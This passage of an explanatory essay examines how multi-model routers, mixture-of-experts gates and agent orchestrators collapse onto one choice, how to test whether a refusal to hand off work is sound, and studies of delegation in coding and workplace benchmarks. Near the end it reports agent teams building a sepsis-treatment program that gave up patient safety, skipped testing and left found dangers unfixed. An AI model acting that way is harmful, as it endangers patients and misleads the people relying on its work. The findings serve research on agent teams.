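Garg and Sagtani (2026), in *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing*, found a collapse in the opposite direction, toward the smallest model. They used four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 model and labelled each query with the cheapest size that answered it fully. In the training data, the smallest model was the right label for 79.3% of queries. They trained three routers on 12,000 queries and tested them on another 3,000. All three chose the smallest model almost every time, with accuracies of 79.3% to 79.4%.

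An experiment to find the cause replaced the information about each query with random numbers. Accuracy was again 79.3%, and it stayed there when the labels were shuffled instead. A router that always gives the most common label is just as accurate, so these routers had learned almost nothing about individual queries.

They then gave the rarer labels more weight in training. Accuracy fell to 41.6%, but the router now correctly identified some queries for every model, including 55% of those that needed the largest. Garg and Sagtani conclude that the task is learnable. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a router that guesses at random also identifies some queries of each kind. Its success rates for the four models would add up to 100%, while the reweighted router's add up to about 125%, so the reweighted router had learned only a little.

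A router that always chooses the cheapest model can score well on average and still do badly where the choice of model matters. On medical exam questions, the smallest model was right 43% of the time and the largest 83%. A developer who checked only the router's 79% accuracy on its own test set would miss this.

The two router collapses probably have the same cause. A router that can hardly tell queries apart makes nearly the same choice for all of them, and its training target determines which choice that is. A router that predicts average quality picks the strongest model, while one that predicts the cheapest adequate model picks the most common label.

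Routers do not always collapse. *Router-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning to decide when to call other models. Its reward rose and its choices became less random within 100 training steps, but a collapsing router can show the same changes. The model also called other models significantly more often on questions that require combining several facts than on easier ones, which is better evidence that it did not collapse.

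### Collapse among experts and options

An older version of the problem occurs inside single neural networks. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, or experts, and a gating network that chooses a few of them for each piece of text. The model underlying *Kimi K2.5*, for example, uses 8 of its 384 experts at a time. Noam Shazeer and colleagues reported in 2017 that gating networks tend to keep choosing the same few experts. Those experts learn faster, so the gating network chooses them even more often.

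This case is the closest of these to the two-module trap, because an expert that the gating network never selects gets no training signal, just as B's slope is zero when *p* is zero. Developers now routinely address this problem. Many add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, while DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, relies mainly on raising the selection scores of underused experts and lowering those of overloaded ones. These measures keep experts in training, but equal use does not guarantee that each learns something different.

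Hierarchical reinforcement learning has a similar problem. A high-level policy chooses among lower-level policies called options, each of which runs until its own stopping rule ends it. When all of these learn together, one option may take over the whole task while the others stay untrained. Options may also shrink to a single step, which leaves every decision to the high-level policy. Researchers discourage this by adding a small penalty for switching or by rewarding options for behaving differently from one another. They may also train the lower-level skills first, which is the backward order that works for A and B.

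The table matches each collapse to its most likely cause.

| Case | What the system falls back on | Most likely cause | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial collapse | The orchestrator alone | Too little exploration, outdated estimates or untrained delegation skills | Inference; no published ablation |
| One-dominant-agent collapse | One sub-agent | Shared reward and a small early advantage | Described without measurements |
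| Routing collapse | The most expensive model | A standing preference for strong models, with poor discrimination between queries | Tests on four benchmarks; the price rule alone has a small effect |
| Majority-label collapse | The cheapest model | Unbalanced labels and uninformative features | Same result with random features and with shuffled labels |
| Expert collapse | A few experts | Only the chosen experts learn | Follows from how the gradient reaches experts |
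| Single-option dominance | One option | The other options get too little practice | Follows from how the options learn |

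## Telling a harmful refusal from a sound one

A module that keeps every task may be right to do so. If a small model answers a query well, passing it to a larger one adds cost and delay, and if the later module is worse at the task, the handoff also makes the result worse. A low handoff rate is therefore weak evidence of a fault, and records of past runs are not enough to determine whether there is one.

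### Three measurements

Developers can tell a harmful refusal from a sound one by measuring three averages on the same kind of task. The solo result is the early module's average when it finishes the task alone. The current handoff result is the pipeline's average when developers force a handoff to the later module as it stands. The trained handoff result is the pipeline's average when they force the handoff again after training the later module on the cases it would receive. Neither this test nor the calculations with A and B come from a published source.

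| Two-module pipeline | Solo | Current handoff | Trained handoff | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B acts well 90% of the time, but A's estimate is 20% | 1 | 2.7 | 3 | False belief |
| B acts well 21% of the time | 1 | 0.63 | 3 | Untrained later module |
| B acts well 21% of the time, and its success is worth only 0.5 | 1 | 0.11 | 0.5 | Sound refusal |

The first row shows a self-confirming belief, which a new estimate corrects. In the second row, B needs training first. In the third, A should keep finishing tasks itself.

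Wu and colleagues came close to running this test in their experiments with web research. Delegating to sub-agents made almost no difference before training and helped afterwards, as we would expect if the later module had been untrained. The match isn't exact, because they trained the orchestrator as well as the sub-agents.

The forced handoffs need not sacrifice much payoff. With B at 21%, about 44 of them would separate B's average payoff of 0.63 from A's solo payoff of 1 by two standard errors. They would lose about 16 points in total, which a fully trained B would make up in eight tasks. Training B probably takes the most resources, but developers can skip it if the current handoff result already beats the solo result. They should also subtract the value of any resources the handoff itself uses. If a handoff to the 90% module used extra computing worth 2, it would net 0.7, and A would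 be right to finish the task itself for 1.

When modules have different goals, the three numbers can be misleading. In the four-module chain with growing rewards, module 1 finishes for 3. If developers force it to hand off, module 2 finishes for 5, so module 1's refusal looks like the result of a false belief. But module 1 predicted this outcome correctly. It gets only half credit for module 2's result, so handing off lowers its own score from 3 to 2.5. Training module 2 on its own score does not change this. Developers therefore need to calculate each result both as the pipeline's payoff and as the early module's own score. If a handoff raises the payoff but lowers the score, they should change how credit is assigned.

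### Choosing the cases and the messages

The trained handoff result depends on which tasks count as "the cases it would receive." In Battigalli's example, X and Y tasks are equally common, and A can tell them apart but B cannot. A finishes the X tasks for 2 each and hands off the Y tasks, on which B earns 6 each. Suppose developers test B only on the X tasks that A keeps. B uses the wrong method and earns nothing, but after training on X tasks it earns 5 on each, so it appears to have been merely untrained. Yet the retrained B would fail on every Y task, and if A handed off everything, the average would drop from 4 to 2.5. The training cases therefore have to include the tasks B already handles, and the comparison has to cover the whole pipeline.

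The test can also classify a harmful refusal as sound. In the units example, A gets a reward of 1.5 for finishing the task itself, and the pipeline gets 1 if A hands off a list in inches. Training B on lists in inches leaves that reward at 1, so A seems right to keep the task. But if A wrote the list in millimetres and B learned to read it, the pipeline would get 2. Developers should therefore let A's messages change during the training too. This matters for orchestrators because forcing a handoff with bad instructions makes a good sub-agent look incompetent.

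Averages can hide differences between easy and hard tasks too. A larger model may also fail on the hardest queries a small model could pass on. *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* ranks a set of queries by difficulty and compares sending different fifths of it from a cheap model to an expensive one. Sending the second-hardest fifth gave an accuracy 6.3 percentage points higher than sending the hardest. A small model's refusal to hand off the hardest queries may therefore be sound, even though it gets most of them wrong.

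### Coding agents that may delegate

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) compared a single coding agent with a main agent that could start parallel sub-agents. The agents built whole programs or libraries and were scored on the share of hidden tests their code passed. Delegation was optional, but on randomly drawn tasks the main agent delegated in every run with the default model, typically to seven to ten sub-agents.

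Sub-agents raised the score on these tasks by about 1 to 5 points and made a run 2.6 to 3.8 times as expensive. For the same money, the single agent did as well or better. Some of the gains are fragile. With the newest model, 2.5 of the 4.7 points came from a single task, on which the score rose from 13.0 to 87.7. Two runs of the same set-up on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so a comparison of two single runs is very weak evidence.

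The gains from sub-agents were larger on hard tasks. On atlas, a task that involves rebuilding a database tool, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 47% of the tests alone and 77% with sub-agents. The single agent seems to have scored lower mainly because it stopped once its own checks passed, with many hidden tests still failing, and not because it worked alone. When the researchers added a short instruction to try out the original program thoroughly before writing code, and to check its own version against what it found, it reached 75% without sub-agents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol passed 88% alone, and sub-agents added only 2 points.

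The averages over 16 hard tasks follow a similar course.

| Model | Score alone | Gain with sub-agents | Extra cost | Gain from the instruction | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4 | +8.8 | +275% | +6.7 | +50% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5 | +6.0 | +291% | +0.8 | +5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5 | +2.8 | +176% | −1.5 | −9% |

The result A gets by working alone can change. If A learned to score 2 instead of 1 on its own, it would be right to refuse any B that acts well less than two thirds of the time, rather than one third. Developers should measure the best A can do alone before blaming it for keeping control, and measure again when they replace either model.

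The instruction helps less than the atlas result suggests. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its median gain over the hard tasks was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for sub-agents, so a few tasks account for much of its average gain. It did not raise the same model's scores in another coding product. It requires a working copy of the program being rebuilt, which most projects lack. On four tasks with only a written specification, telling the agent to check every example in the specification lowered all four scores.

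Lyu and colleagues also found big differences in how readily models delegate. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, Opus 5.5 started between 4 and 13 sub-agents on four of ten tasks. On three of those, the version with sub-agents scored 12.6 to 18.6 points higher than the version without them. On the other six tasks it started at most two, and the two versions scored within 2 points of each other. This looks like good judgement, though each figure comes from a single run. Grok 4.6 and MiniMax-M3 were also allowed to delegate but never did on two hard tasks. The study reports no runs in which these two models were forced to delegate, so it is unclear whether their refusals did any harm.

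In a separate experiment, the researchers ran agents for hours and told the main agent to use sub-agents aggressively. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the main agent and its sub-agents finished 16 points ahead of the single agent on one task and 20 points behind on another. Sub-agents seem to help partly because each starts with an empty conversation. When both started from the same code, a single agent whose conversation was cleared every three hours did about as well as a new team of sub-agents at equal cost.

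### Benchmarks with chosen and forced handoffs

Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure refusals directly in *MS-EVAL*. Annotators marked 89 of 166 workplace tasks as ones the main agent should partly delegate, and the other 77 as ones it could do efficiently alone. The main agents mostly chose for themselves whether to delegate, but in one variant the prompt included the annotators' delegation plan.

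The last two columns below compare each system with the same model working alone, on tasks where the system delegated. The ratios are calculated from indices in the paper, and the cost ratio covers only successful tasks.

| Main agent | Missed delegations | Needless delegations | Success ratio | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 0.74 | 2.6 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 0.75 | 1.7 |
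| Kimi-K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 1.29 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 1.02 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the annotators' plan | 2.2% | 1.3% | 0.98 | 3.2 |

Kimi-K3 skipped half of the delegations that the annotators wanted, yet it was the only model for which delegating improved success, speed and cost together. Its refusals may have been part of the reason. The annotators marked tasks for delegation if the work could run in parallel or would otherwise fill the main agent's context, but they did not check whether delegating improved the results. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed their plan almost perfectly, it succeeded about as often as it did alone, took about 13% fewer critical steps and cost more than three times as much. Refusing to delegate would have made that model somewhat slower but much cheaper.

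How often the main agent delegated also depended on how the designers described the sub-agents. DeepSeek-V4-Flash missed 52.8% of the marked delegations with general-purpose sub-agents and 16.8% with specialists, such as a financial analyst. But with specialists, its needless delegations rose from 9.0% to 57.1%. Ding and colleagues also found that in 305 of 625 cases where the system with sub-agents beat the single agent, the main agent had not delegated at all, so some of the difference between the two systems must come from their prompts or from chance.

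*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, forces the handoff by barring the main agent from using tools or answering by itself, and by hiding part of the task from it. Across eight kinds of task, the best main agent, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5, while the best model working alone averaged 24.4. The gap is weak evidence for delegation, because the models tested alone were the weaker ones that served as sub-agents, and GPT-5.4 was not among them.

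One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, appears in both roles, averaging 33.1 as a main agent and 23.8 alone. It did better with sub-agents on six of the eight kinds of task. Even this comparison is loose, since its sub-agents could be other models. The range among main agents is more informative. They all used the same pool of sub-agents, but their averages ran from 25.2 to 50.5, so scores from a forced handoff reflect the sender's skill as well as the receiver's.

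Gao and colleagues then gave main agents notes from earlier runs, including a profile of how well each available sub-agent model had performed. The notes raised GPT-5.4's scores on four kinds of task by 0.3 to 6.5 points. Removing the profiles lowered the average score by 2.5 points, more than removing either of the other two kinds of note. The sub-agents had not changed, so better estimates of their abilities were enough to help, as we would expect if false beliefs were part of the problem. But each kind of task had only 50 examples, so the differences could partly be noise.

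### Folding sub-agents back into one agent

Companies sometimes have the opposite problem to a stuck pipeline: their systems hand off constantly and perform worse as a result. In Anthropic's *Building agents* (October 2026), Diane Sarkis advises many business customers to fold their routers, planners and specialist sub-agents into one main agent, which loads "skills" (sets of instructions for particular jobs) when it needs them. Sarkis recommends keeping sub-agents if a single agent measurably deteriorates as its context fills up, if several tasks need to run in parallel with fresh contexts, or if a single agent struggles to choose among its tools or has conflicting instructions.

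The advice is based on comparisons across several customers' systems, where developers had designed in the handoffs. *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents* (Shazal and Koen, 2026) reports that a single agent with skills "consistently" beat the sub-agent design on quality, and often on cost and speed. The October article makes the same claim but uses the word "frequently". Anthropic does not name the customers, so outsiders cannot check how typical they are.

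Shazal and Koen attribute much of the difference to lost information. The main agent in a shopping system has the customer's cart, preferences and conversation, and each handoff passes on only part of this. They still favour a sub-agent for deep research, where it can read many documents and return a short answer. They also make an exception for a specialist agent with its own legal requirements, such as one for a pharmacy, but recommend that it take over the conversation completely until the job is done, because sending every message through the main agent would lose information each time.

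According to KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German summary of the October article, one customer's system ran about twice as fast as its earlier multi-agent version. The summary also describes companies where each team improves its own sub-agent's test scores and nobody measures the whole system. Those teams have built the agent version of the game, and they can learn little about the pipeline from good scores on every part.

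| Evidence | Who decides on handoffs | Solo result | Current handoff result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyu and colleagues, random tasks | The main agent | Yes | Yes, where it delegated |
| Ding and colleagues | The main agent, or the annotators' plan | Yes | Yes |
| Gao and colleagues | The experimenters | Only for the sub-agents' models | Yes |
| Anthropic | The system's designers | Yes, after a redesign | Yes |

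None of these comparisons includes results for trained handoffs. They can show that delegation is not worthwhile with today's sub-agents, but it might become worthwhile after training.

### Handing off too readily

Anthropic's early research agents made the opposite mistake, handing off work unnecessarily. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's account of agents that started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. Developers can check for this error by reversing the test and making A finish some of the tasks it normally passes on. If A has had no practice at finishing tasks, they should train it to do so before comparing the results.

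Whether a system hands off work can affect more than speed and cost. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job to a single agent and to a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The manager divided the work into eight parts and had no tools for editing files, so the design forced it to hand off the work.

One job was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked it to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would alone bring the average to $1,445. The agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice, and teams gave up more safety than single agents did. With Mythos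 Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix a danger to patients when they found one. Many kept to their own part of the job. This resembles the chain with growing costs, where each module leaves a tedious check to the next, except that here no last module has to do it. Similarly, in the coding study, a team building a Lua interpreter gave each standard library to a different sub-agent. Of the 76 tests that only the single agent's version passed, 69 needed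 connections between parts, and no agent had been assigned to build those connections.

The researchers estimated the safety gap between teams and single agents across all five models, first without and then with controls for whether a run included testing, discovery of harm and an attempted fix. The controls reduced the estimate from 24 points to 4, so these behaviours account for 84% of the gap. That figure is probably less reliable than it looks. The researchers told a language model how each run ended before it labelled the behaviours, which could have influenced its labels despite instructions to rely on quotations. On a second job, building a news recommender, the behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one of the five models.

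Having agents review each other's work, sometimes with instructions to look for safety problems, did not reliably close the gap between teams and single agents. Neither did making every programmer responsible for the safety of the whole system. Making one programmer the safety lead, with authority to change any file, helped more. The most dependable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. On the sepsis task, this combination brought every model's team back into the range of single agents.

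The safety lead changes what happens after a handoff but does not reduce the number of handoffs. A team that does worse than a single agent may therefore need someone responsible for the joint result. Giving the whole job to one agent is only one way to provide that.
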